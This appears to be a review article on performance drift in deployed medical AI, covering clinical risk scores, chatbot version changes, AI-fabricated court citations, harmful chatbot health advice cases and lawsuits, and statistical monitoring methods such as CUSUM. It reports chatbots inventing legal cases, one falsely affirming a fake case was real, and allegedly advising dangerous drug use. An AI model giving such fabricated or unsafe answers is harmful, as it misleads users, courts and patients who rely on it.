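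More direct evidence that old data can distort a model's predictions comes from BEACON, which warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in the intensive care unit of the University Hospital of Bern, Switzerland. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) used logs of every prediction to examine BEACON's alerts for 212 patients over 114 days. As the time since a patient's last laboratory test grew from under 2 hours to over 22, the predicted risk fell, even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Doctors at the bedside could not see this pattern. If the hospital began to order fewer blood tests, BEACON could miss more patients even with no change in their health or the software.

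### Fewer events, more false alarms

The largest study of drift in a deployed risk score examined the Care Assessment Needs score, which staff at the US Veterans Health Administration use to decide who needs extra attention. The score estimates a veteran's chance of dying or being hospitalized within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied one fixed version to about 5.5 million veterans a year and compared the scores from December 2016 with those from December 2020, counting the top tenth as high-risk.

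Among veterans the score labeled high-risk, the share who died or were hospitalized fell from 18.3% in 2016 to 14.3% in 2020, and false alarms rose by about 18,000. Nearly all of this change follows from deaths and hospital admissions becoming less common. They fell from 3.8% of veterans to 3.0%, but the score still flagged one veteran in ten. In 2016, it flagged about 48% of those who died or were hospitalized. If it had flagged the same share in 2020, the proportion of correct flags would have dropped to 14.4%, close to the observed 14.3%. Overall accuracy was 89.9% in both years, and the AUC was also stable. Retraining the model without the inputs that had changed most did not reduce the drift, as one would expect if the inputs were not the main cause.

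So the main change was in the patients' outcomes, not in how well the score ranked them. Many veterans probably avoided hospital during the pandemic, and some of them may have been just as ill as those admitted in 2016. Whatever the reason, a nurse's list of people to call had become less useful. Kolla and colleagues also found that the predicted probabilities had become inaccurate for the veterans at highest risk, for whom they matter most.

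Kolla and colleagues found no significant change in any of their measures of the same score's performance between 2016 and 2018, before the pandemic. The 2016 baseline may slightly overstate that performance because developers had trained the model on data from that year, which makes the lack of a decline by 2018 more impressive.

### A new test kit at Clalit

Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, detected a drift in its data before it did much harm. Its model predicts which patients with chronic illnesses will need hospital care within a year. Nurses use the prediction to decide whether to check on a patient every six months or every two years. Clalit trained the model in 2020 on records from January 2018 to January 2019 and tested it on records from the following year. The model uses 48 inputs, including the patient's last reading of lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme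 that damaged tissue releases into the blood.

In March 2023, Clalit's laboratories switched to a new LDH test kit that gave different readings. Clalit was monitoring the distribution of each of the model's inputs, and in mid-2023 the monitoring flagged LDH. An investigation traced the shift to the kit. The distribution kept shifting for the next 18 months. A likely reason is that the model uses each patient's most recent reading, so a patient's input changed only when that person next had a blood test.

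The researchers ran the model retrospectively at three-month intervals from June 2023 to September 2024, with and without a correction for the new kit. By the end, the uncorrected readings would have shifted the predicted risk by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than one point for about 1%. Noori and colleagues, who report the case, describe such errors as clinically meaningful. Among a million patients, about 10,000 would have had their predicted risk shifted by more than one point, and those near a cutoff could have waited too long for a check. For most patients the errors look too small to matter, since a change from 12.0% to 12.1% would rarely alter a nurse's schedule.

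The analysis compares two sets of predictions with each other, not with outcomes, so it can't establish whether any patient was harmed. The predictions changed little, mainly because LDH had little influence on the score. If the laboratories had changed the test for a more important input, the same monitoring would have raised the same alarm, but the predictions would have been much further off by the time anyone responded.

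### Systems that stayed stable

Some deployed models keep performing well for years. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) followed models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium in several hospitals. Their AUCs stayed steady, including during the pandemic. Calibration shifted in some cases, but not enough to make the models less useful for clinical decisions.

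*Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* reports on a system that looks for traces of leukaemia remaining after treatment. Between May and November 2024, the laboratory ran 874 patient samples through it. Only 26 (3%) triggered a drift alert, and most of these were individual outliers. The laboratory had defined drift in advance as five samples shifted in the same direction on one day, which never happened. However, six months is a short period, and stable inputs don't guarantee correct answers.

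Drift can also reverse. *Deployment of a Robust and Explainable Mortality Prediction Model* (2023) found that in 2021, during the pandemic, patients' lactate and albumin values differed significantly from those in the training data, but in 2023 they no longer did. A hospital that had retrained its model on the 2021 data alone might have fitted it to temporary conditions. Some disruptions last only days. In New York, Noori and colleagues found that a model that predicts whether patients will turn up for appointments performed worse during severe weather.

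A model's average accuracy can stay stable while its accuracy falls for some patients. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (2023) searched for medical outcomes that had become harder to predict with the previous year's model. The pandemic could easily have affected many of the outcomes the study identified for 2020, such as coughs, bronchitis and sinus infections. Using the outdated model reduced accuracy much more within the affected subgroups than across the whole population. Checking results for every subgroup would reveal more of these losses but also produce more false alarms, because results for small groups vary more by chance.

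### Where the 90% figure comes from

Papers on medical AI often repeat the claim that over 90% of models degrade. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses the figure to argue for monitoring a tool that detects bleeding in the brain. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that most clinical AI models lose a substantial part of their effectiveness within years of deployment. Both papers cite *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022).

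In that study, Vela and colleagues trained four standard types of model on each of 32 datasets from healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather. They then simulated using the models over time without retraining them. Performance declined in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. This is good evidence that performance commonly declines with age in models that predict things like prices or weather from past data. The study did not follow any clinical AI system in use, so a hospital can't use the result to estimate how likely its sepsis model is to fail. The result also has no bearing on chatbots, which the study did not include.

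The evidence from medicine is more mixed. Guan and colleagues describe a study of 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland in which models that predicted deaths remained effective for more than a year after training and then declined gradually. Whether a model has degraded also depends on the measure. Between 2016 and 2020, the veterans' score degraded when measured by the share of its flags that were correct, but not when measured by accuracy or the AUC. The percentage of models that degrade therefore means little without a stated measure, a period and the minimum loss that counts as degradation.

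### Chatbots from one version to the next

A hospital can keep a risk model fixed for years, but the supplier of a chatbot may replace the model behind it several times in that period. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 improved at the same task. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's score dropped by only about four percentage points.

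The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. The programs themselves had not become that much worse, although many readers of the study concluded that GPT-4 had become less intelligent. Guan and colleagues highlight another of the study's findings, that GPT-4 had become less likely to follow users' instructions. Either change could suddenly break a product built on GPT-4, though the formatting would not have mattered to a patient reading the answer.

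Warnings around medical advice became much less common between 2022 and 2025. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) counted how often models added a medical disclaimer, such as a reminder that they are not a doctor. The share of answers to medical questions that included one fell from 26.3% for models from 2022 to about 1% for models from 2025. For interpretations of medical images, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to about 1% in 2025.

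An accuracy test would miss this change, because an answer can be just as accurate without a disclaimer. The change could still increase harm by making users more likely to act on errors. The size of that effect is unclear, since the study did not test users and people may ignore a warning they have seen many times. The models also became more accurate over these years, so total harm could have fallen even if people now trust each answer more.

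More recent comparisons suggest that newer versions usually give better answers, with some exceptions. Claude Fable 5.2 did no better than Fable 5.1 on the Thai court cases, and GPT-5 gave both current and outdated medical recommendations more often than GPT-4o did.

These tests compared models side by side, usually through the API, so they can't show what ordinary chatbot users experienced over the same months. To measure that, researchers would have to ask the consumer product the same medical and legal questions every week and save the answers.

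### Clinicians who work with AI

The people who use a system can also change, for better or worse. The best field evidence of benefit comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Its AI Consult tool uses a language model to check a clinician's notes during the visit and interrupts only if it finds a possible error. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits in 15 clinics in early 2025, some with clinicians who had the tool and some with clinicians who did not. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

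Because both groups worked in the same period, a seasonal change in illnesses can't easily explain the difference. The clinicians with AI Consult also triggered fewer of its most serious warnings as the study went on, which suggests they were learning from the tool. But the benefit depended on an active effort to get clinicians to use it, so a clinic that merely installed it might gain much less. The share of patients who said they were not feeling better did not differ significantly between the groups. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, took part in the study. Noori and colleagues cite the study as evidence that AI can already reduce errors in countries with fewer doctors.

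By contrast, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas less often when working without AI after the centres introduced it to help detect them. Adenomas are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The centres used AI for some patients but not others. In colonoscopies without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after.

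The AI was switched off in all of these procedures, so its accuracy can't explain the fall. One explanation is that doctors who had got used to AI searched less carefully without it. If so, tests of the AI would not have detected the problem.

But the patients or the working conditions may have changed instead. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of colonoscopies, compared with 28.4% before AI was introduced. Either doctors lost more skill than the AI made up for, or something else lowered detection for everyone. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The study did not assign patients or doctors at random, and three months is a short time for experienced specialists to lose a skill. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then compare how many adenomas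 each group finds unaided.

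## Case reports, court records and lawsuits

Court decisions and medical case reports can show, sometimes with exact dates, how one piece of bad advice got past everyone who could have stopped it. Studies of deployed systems seldom show this because they average over many patients.

### A database of court decisions

In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, a suit against an airline. The lawyers had cited cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that it was. The judge also ordered them to send letters of explanation to the six real judges named as authors of the fake opinions.

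Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions from courts around the world about material made up by AI. Charlotin includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that someone relied on material the AI had made up. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, although he includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved. The database doesn't try to cover every fake citation.

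The database held 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By October 10, 2026, it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. It grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and has grown by about five a day since.

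Many entries record only a warning. Of the 587 US entries that involve a lawyer, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 record a payment (median $3,000). Charlotin lists a judge, rather than a litigant or lawyer, as the AI user in a January 2026 entry from the High Court of Andhra Pradesh in India, which involved four fabricated cases.

### Who files them

People without a lawyer account for 885 of the US entries, more than lawyers do. *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, a Stanford analysis by Pfefferkorn, covers lawyers' filings in 114 US cases from June 2023 to October 2025. The cases involved 129 law firms and government offices. Half of these were lawyers working alone, and another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. The plaintiff's side submitted the filings in 56% of cases and the defendant's side in 31%.

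Pfefferkorn suggests that lawyers in small practices find AI tools very attractive because they are short of time and support. That may be right, but the analysis doesn't compare small firms' share of the database with their share of all court filings. If small firms file most of the briefs in ordinary disputes, they would dominate the database even without being more careless than large firms.

The AI tool was identified in only 34 of the 114 cases. ChatGPT was involved in 18 of those, which may be because most lawyers use it. Vaquill found products sold to lawyers in roughly 30 to 40 of the 117 later entries where a tool is named, which fits the earlier finding that legal research tools with retrieval still make errors.

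The database lists the tool as "implied" or "unidentified" in 466 of the 587 US lawyer entries. Without knowing the product and its version, researchers can't use these records to tell whether an update made a tool better or worse.

### A family dispute in Oregon

The largest US penalty in the database comes from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Joanne Couvrette sued two of her brothers in 2021 over control of the family winery and sought $12 million, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*. Stephen Brigandi, a California lawyer, represented her for free. He was not licensed in Oregon, so a local lawyer, Timothy Murphy, also had to take part.

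Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* reconstructs the sequence of filings from the court's orders. On January 31, 2025, Couvrette's side asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, in a brief that cited two nonexistent cases. On April 4, the brothers' lawyers pointed these out and suggested that AI had hallucinated them. The same day, Couvrette's side filed a second brief that cited seven more nonexistent cases. Three weeks later it filed a notice of corrections, which the judge found did not explain or fix the passages that relied on the fake cases. On May 2, it filed a third brief with another six nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations attributed to real sources.

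The brothers' lawyers then asked for sanctions. On May 26, Couvrette's side filed amended briefs that left out the fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases had been cited to support. Judge Mark Clarke called this an attempted coverup.

In December 2025, Clarke fined Brigandi $15,500: $500 for each of the 15 cases and $1,000 for each of the eight quotations. In March 2026, Clarke ordered the two lawyers to pay $94,704.38 of the brothers' legal fees, which brought the total to $110,204.38. Murphy's share was 15% of the fees. Murphy hadn't written the briefs and had only skimmed the first one, three days after Brigandi filed it.

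Clarke dismissed Couvrette's claims with prejudice, so Couvrette can't bring them again, and no court decided whether they had merit. According to *Use of AI-hallucinated cases results in $100K in penalties and dismissal* (Thiele, 2026), Clarke found that client and lawyer shared responsibility. The brothers had presented evidence that Couvrette probably drafted the briefs with AI, and neither Couvrette nor Brigandi rebutted it. Brigandi has since told the court that he never used AI. Clarke later ruled for the brothers on a counterclaim, and Couvrette's side appealed in July 2026.

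The other side took nine weeks to flag the first two fake cases, even with $12 million at stake. Some opponents never check: Thiele describes a Minnesota case in which the opposing lawyer admitted to not having read the cases in the brief, so it was the judge who discovered, after the hearing, that some didn't exist.

The size of a penalty is a poor measure of how badly the AI performed. In *Doiban*, another Oregon case, a lawyer filed at least 15 fabricated citations and nine fabricated quotations, about as many as in *Couvrette*. The court capped the fine at $10,000, partly because the lawyer gave a detailed explanation and changed the office's procedures. A firm that promptly admitted to two fake citations received no sanction, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026).

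### Why the count keeps rising

Vaquill counted 4 US entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by October 12. The number may have risen because more lawyers are using AI, because judges and opponents are checking more, or because the AI is making more errors.

eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection is the explanation, because people would then also have found many more cases from 2023 and 2024. But Charlotin collects court decisions rather than filings. If nobody checked a fake citation in 2024, there is no decision about it to find now. Still, some courts do report a real increase in their own work. Erin Lagesen, chief judge of the Oregon Court of Appeals, described "a rapidly escalating number of filings" with fabricated authority, according to the State of Oregon.

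Wider use explains part of the growth but probably not all of it. The 2026 entries are arriving at about 460 a year, more than twice the 2025 total. In the Thomson Reuters surveys, the share of law firm respondents whose organisation used generative AI grew by only about half over the same period. The rest could come from lawyers using AI more often, more checking, or more errors per brief.

The rise is weak evidence about current models, because decisions lag behind the technology. Clarke's first sanctions order came more than ten months after the first fake citations in *Couvrette*, so many decisions from 2026 probably concern text that models wrote in 2025. Newer models may invent far less. Claude Fable 5.1 didn't invent any sections of law in the Thai tests. If lawyers' tools improve in the same way, the database could keep growing for a year after the error rate has fallen.

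### Real cases that are no longer good law

Charlotin labels each entry with the kinds of error the court found. One label, for precedents that a later court has overturned, can be used to look for stale advice. Of the 100 entries dated December 3–15, 2025, or January 13–26, 2026 (50 from each period), 88 involve fabricated case law and only four involve overturned case law. None has a label for a repealed or amended statute.

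The four cases are *Berg v. Wondra* in Oregon, *Chu v Darmali* in Australia, *Tolbert v. State* in Georgia and *Riverchase v. Goldwyn* in Kansas. In three of them, the person who used AI had no lawyer. All four filings also contained other errors, such as invented cases or false quotations, so each court had another reason to distrust them. Two periods of about two weeks may not be typical of the whole database, but they suggest that courts rarely record this kind of error.

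That doesn't mean the error itself is rare. In the German and Chinese tests, models very often applied the wrong version of the law. A lawyer who checks only whether a case exists won't notice that it has been overruled. Even a judge who notices has no particular reason to suspect AI, because lawyers cited overruled cases long before chatbots existed. The judge may correct the mistake without mentioning AI, and then the decision doesn't qualify for the database.

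To see how strong this effect could be, suppose that equally many AI-assisted filings contain a fabricated case and an overruled one. Judges and opponents notice half of the fabricated cases and attribute 90% of those to AI. They notice a fifth of the overruled cases and attribute 10% of those to AI. Then 45% of the filings with fabricated cases would enter the database but only 2% of those with overruled cases, a ratio of about 22 to 1, the same as 88 to 4. The real ratio of errors could therefore be anywhere from heavily lopsided to about even.

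### Bromide instead of table salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a case from Seattle in which a 60-year-old man came to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. He did not report taking any medicines or supplements, and doctors found out about his chatbot use only because he eventually mentioned it.

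A blood test showed too much chloride, but the other results didn't fit. Bromide can register as chloride on the standard test, and after consulting poison specialists the doctors suspected bromism, or bromide poisoning. Bromism was a familiar cause of psychiatric illness in the early twentieth century, when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide. The man's bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, about 230 times the upper limit of normal.

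Within a day of admission, the patient was hallucinating and tried to escape, so the doctors held him involuntarily and gave him an antipsychotic drug. He recovered over three weeks. As he improved, he said he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet as an experiment. After consulting ChatGPT, he had bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

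Eichenberger and colleagues never saw the patient's conversation with the chatbot. They infer from the dates that he used either ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, but they don't know what he asked, what else he had told it, or whether its answers included a warning. He had read there that bromide can replace chloride, but they think the answer probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

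The doctors' test makes the man's account plausible, but a differently worded question could have produced a different answer. Some retellings go further than the evidence. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* states as fact that the chatbot suggested he swap table salt for sodium bromide. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, so if the man saw an answer like the one the doctors got, its main error was failing to tell him not to eat bromide.

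Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms, which say that its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition and that users should not rely on the output as their only source.

The report is evidence that ChatGPT answered this question badly, but not that its answers got worse, because nothing in it suggests that earlier answers were better. The doctors were lucky that the poison distorted a routine blood test.

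### Lawsuits over medical advice

Unlike the bromide report, lawsuits can include the chatbot conversations, because plaintiffs often still have them. In July 2026, Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), he began using ChatGPT in June 2024, when it ran on GPT-4o, and came to rely on it for advice about his bowel and prostate problems. He alleges that the chatbot diagnosed him with a disorder of the part of the nervous system that regulates functions such as blood pressure. When he had dizzy spells, it allegedly told him to rest in a recliner and not to consider them serious until he had at least eight to ten more.

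On the morning of July 13, 2025, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed a man who had told ChatGPT hours earlier about tenderness in his groin. ChatGPT had allegedly replied that this was "not something dangerous". His doctors said his immobility was the likely cause of the clots, according to the complaint.

The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT gave Winters fewer disclaimers the longer he used it. When he asked about a numb thigh in October 2024, it told him when to seek medical attention and recommended seeing a healthcare provider. When he asked about a prostate test result in February 2025, it explained the result without that advice and offered to help with a treatment plan.

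If that is accurate, there are several possible reasons. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in January and March 2025, and in April it gave ChatGPT a new way of remembering past conversations. Long conversations may also have weakened the warnings, or the later questions may have been less likely to trigger one. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou found that disclaimers had become rare across many models by 2025, so Winters's experience would not be unusual. To separate these explanations, someone would have to ask each version of GPT-4o the same questions, with and without his earlier conversations. OpenAI may be the only one able to do this.

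An OpenAI spokesperson responded to the lawsuit by saying that ChatGPT is not designed to replace a healthcare provider, according to CBS News' *OpenAI faces lawsuit alleging ChatGPT provided inaccurate medical advice* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* reports that the court has grouped the case with other suits over ChatGPT.

Other plaintiffs make similar claims about drugs:

- In a suit over a fatal overdose, the complaint alleges that GPT-4o recommended drugs and doses to a user named Sam and pushed increasingly dangerous combinations, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. OpenAI told *The New York Times* that the conversations took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available.
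- David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications and doses before he was in hospital with mental health problems, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026).
- The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

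Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave users dangerous medical advice and caused other harms, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI said it was cooperating with an investigation by a coalition of state attorneys general and took their concerns seriously, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reports.

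A complaint gives one side's account and quotes the messages that support that account. Even a complete transcript would not show what the person would have done without the chatbot. Winters says relatives urged him to seek care, which suggests he might have gone to a doctor. But he had spent years seeing doctors who, by his account, largely dismissed his symptoms.

Lawsuits also can't show how common such harm is. If ChatGPT's advice seriously harmed one in a million of the 300 million people who ask it about health each week, it would harm about 300 people a week, or more than 15,000 a year. Most would probably never connect the harm to the chatbot, let alone sue, so a handful of lawsuits could result from that rate or from one a hundred times lower. People whom a chatbot sent to hospital in time have no reason to sue, so court records can't show whether the advice does more good than harm.

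## Methods for detecting degradation and restoring performance

Complaints can come long after the advice was given. Scott Winters, for example, sued OpenAI a year after the advice he complained of. To notice bad advice sooner, an operator can monitor the questions or patient data that go into the system, the advice that comes out, and how often that advice is correct. Inputs and outputs are available immediately, but they show only that something has changed. Determining whether the advice got worse requires correct answers to compare it with, and these can arrive months late, require a specialist's time, or never arrive.

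### Comparing inputs

To look for input drift, an operator compares recent inputs with a reference set from the time of testing. For a single number such as age, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F_new(x) − F_ref(x)|

F(x) is the share of patients whose value is x or lower. If 70% of patients were under 65 when the hospital tested its model and 40% are now, D is at least 0.30. The population stability index (PSI) sorts the values into bins and adds up the changes:

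PSI = Σ (q_i − p_i) ln(q_i / p_i)

Here p_i and q_i are the shares of the reference patients and the new patients in bin i. With one bin for patients under 65 and one for the rest, the same shift gives a PSI of 0.38. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI above 0.25 is a large shift.

The result of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test depends heavily on the amount of data. With 200 patients in each set, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions has to reach about 14 percentage points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. With 100,000 in each, 0.6 points is enough, and a shift that small may not affect anyone's care. The population stability index (PSI) has fixed cut-offs, but its value depends on how the data are binned. If everyone over 65 is in one bin, the index won't change when the typical patient in that bin goes from 70 to 85.

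Both methods examine one variable at a time. Checking a model with 48 inputs, like Clalit's, at the 5% level would produce two or three false alarms each time even if nothing had changed. Separate checks can also miss a change in how the inputs relate to each other. Rotalinti and colleagues give the example of age and obesity, whose relationship may shift as people's lifestyles change.

Because X-rays and typed questions have no short list of variables to compare, the operator can use a neural network to turn each one into a few hundred numbers, then calculate the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how much two sets of these items differ. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, a program shuffles the items between the two sets many times and counts how often the discrepancy is at least as large.

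### Shifted inputs or falling accuracy

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested whether monitoring a model's inputs or its accuracy would reveal a real change in the data. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group between 2016 and 2020, and a model that looks for 14 conditions. In March 2020, patients with COVID-19 began to arrive while many other patients stayed away, and radiologists could easily see the difference in the images. The model's average AUC barely changed, but a test that combined the images with the model's outputs detected the shift after a delay.

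The change showed up in the inputs but never in the accuracy figures. The study found no later fall in accuracy, so it doesn't show that the alarm would have protected anyone. But the researchers may have missed a fall, because they relied on software to extract the right answers from radiologists' reports, and it may have coped badly with reports about a new disease. Averages can also hide a decline. When the researchers changed the mix of patients from two hospital sites, the average scores moved by less than 3%, while scores for individual conditions were more sensitive but much noisier.

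The input test needed a lot of data. Kore and colleagues replaced a growing share of the recent images, up to half, with images of men. The test never detected the change with samples of 500 images, and with samples of 4,000 it detected the change once 40% had been replaced. A small hospital might need months to take 4,000 chest X-rays. The test was also more sensitive to some patients than others. It detected a 5% addition of people aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% addition for people over 65.

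In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested whether such alarms respond to changes that matter. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them, and ran two public models on the results. An alarm based on the models' internal representation of the image went off in 97% of cases, and one based on their outputs went off in 52%.

The researchers then changed the representation in a way that could not affect the outputs. In the last step of these models, the program multiplies the representation h by a matrix W and adds a constant b. If Wδ = 0, then

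W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b

so adding δ changes the representation and leaves every output the same. The representation alarm went off in all six of these trials and the output alarm in none. An operator who treated every representation alarm as a sign of worse advice would have been wrong six times.

The output alarm can also detect changes that the representation alarm misses. In two further models, Badea and colleagues shifted the outputs directly. The output alarm detected the four larger shifts, which made the predicted probabilities less accurate, while the representation alarm detected none of them.

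The best alarm for predicting harm depends on how harm is measured. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A shift in the average output probabilities predicted how much this score would worsen, with less than half the error of a simple baseline. The same signal predicted losses in AUC less accurately than the baseline did, and a representation signal predicted them best. The image changes were artificial, and the two main models were weak, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71. Still, two better models showed the same difference between the alarms. In practice, there is good reason to inspect the scanner after a representation alarm and to check the advice after an output alarm.

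Concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged will escape all of these alarms, so an operator also needs the right answers.

### Late outcomes, missing outcomes and treated patients

When outcomes arrive, an operator can compare the system's current score with its score in testing and investigate if the drop exceeds a set margin. Calibration is worth tracking as well as the AUC, because it worsened first in two of the systems that Kopanitsa followed. A simple check is to divide the number of events by the sum of the predicted risks. If a model's predictions for 1,000 patients add up to 80 cases of sepsis and 60 occur, the ratio is 0.75, and the model has overstated the risk by a third.

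Some outcomes take too long to observe to be useful for monitoring. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, suggest tracking an earlier event. For example, a hospital could check a model that predicts 30-day survival against five-day survival. The earlier outcome doesn't have to be a precise guide, because a false alarm only takes someone time to investigate.

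Other outcomes are available only for some patients, and those patients may not be typical. In an example adapted from Kore and colleagues, a hospital checks the model's results for 90 men and 10 women every month because that was once the mix of its patients. The model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, so the measured error rate is 9.2%. If the hospital's mix reverses, the real error rate rises to 18.8%, but the measured rate stays at 9.2% because the sample hasn't changed. An input alarm can't measure accuracy, but it can alert the reviewers that their sample is out of date.

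Treatment creates a harder problem because a warning that lets doctors prevent the event looks like a false alarm, as in the septic shock example. Feng and colleagues point out that the more effective a warning model is, the faster it will appear to degrade.

The cleanest solution is to hide the warnings for a few randomly chosen patients and see what happens to them. This is hard to justify once doctors believe the warnings help. It would also be slow. If a hospital hid the warnings for 5% of 10,000 patients a year and 4% of those patients went into shock, it would have only 20 cases a year to learn from. The alternative is to estimate statistically what would have happened without treatment, but that requires records of everything that influenced both the decision to treat and the outcome, for as long as the monitoring continues. Feng and colleagues conclude that there is no definitive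 solution yet.

### Control charts

Even a stable system has good and bad weeks. A control chart sets limits on how much variation to expect, so that staff investigate only when a result goes beyond them. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is designed for small changes that persist. SAS's *XCHART Statement*, a page of software documentation, gives the formula for detecting a rise:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k), starting from S_0 = 0

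If the chart tracks a weekly error rate, z_t is the number of standard errors by which week t's rate exceeds its normal level. The allowance k absorbs ordinary variation, and the alarm goes off when S_t exceeds a limit h. S_t can't fall below zero, so a run of good weeks can't push it low enough to hide a later decline.

If k = 0.5 and h = 4, and z is 0.2, 1.5, 0.9, 1.8, 1.4 and 2.0 in six successive weeks, then S is 0, 1.0, 1.4, 2.7, 3.6 and 5.1, and the alarm goes off in week six. No single week was more than two standard errors above normal, so someone who judged each week separately might have dismissed them all. *CUSUM*, a paper on medical procedures, describes a simpler chart for results that are either right or wrong. If the target is 90% success, each failure adds 0.9 and each success subtracts 0.1, so the line stays roughly level while performance is on target.

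A higher h reduces false alarms but delays detection. With k = 0.5, h = 4 and normally distributed results, a stable system sets off a false alarm about once in 336 weeks, and a lasting rise of one standard error takes about eight weeks to detect. Raising h to 5 cuts false alarms to about one in 930 weeks but adds two weeks to the delay. Prathapan and others have built a tool, AIM-CU, that calculates the settings and the likely delay from the false-alarm rate an operator will accept.

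*Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) used CUSUM to track how often a breast cancer model called an image negative, which can be measured without knowing the patients' diagnoses. CUSUM detected an abrupt change of 1.5 standard deviations in five days on average, with about 293 days between false alarms. That is fast, but the change was large. For a model that normally calls 90% of 40 daily images negative, 1.5 standard deviations is about seven percentage points.

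CUSUM also has advantages for detecting slow drift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* notes that methods comparing separate windows of data tend to be worse at finding small, gradual changes. But CUSUM's users have to decide in advance what size of change to look for, and Gomon, Putter and colleagues (2022) warn in *CGR-CUSUM* that a wrong guess can cause false alarms in charts of survival.

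Running many charts also causes false alarms. If each of 20 independent charts has a 5% chance of a false alarm over some period, the chance of at least one is 64%. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested monitoring software at two NHS trusts, using past chest X-rays and two commercial AI tools. They ran separate charts for each finding, tool and direction of change, after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Four charts signalled a change, including one for a tool that had begun to report masses in the middle of the chest more often. The researchers had not corrected for the number of charts, so some of these signals may be due to chance. The chart results came from only one trust, because the software deleted the raw data after 30 days and the researchers tried to extract the other trust's data too late.

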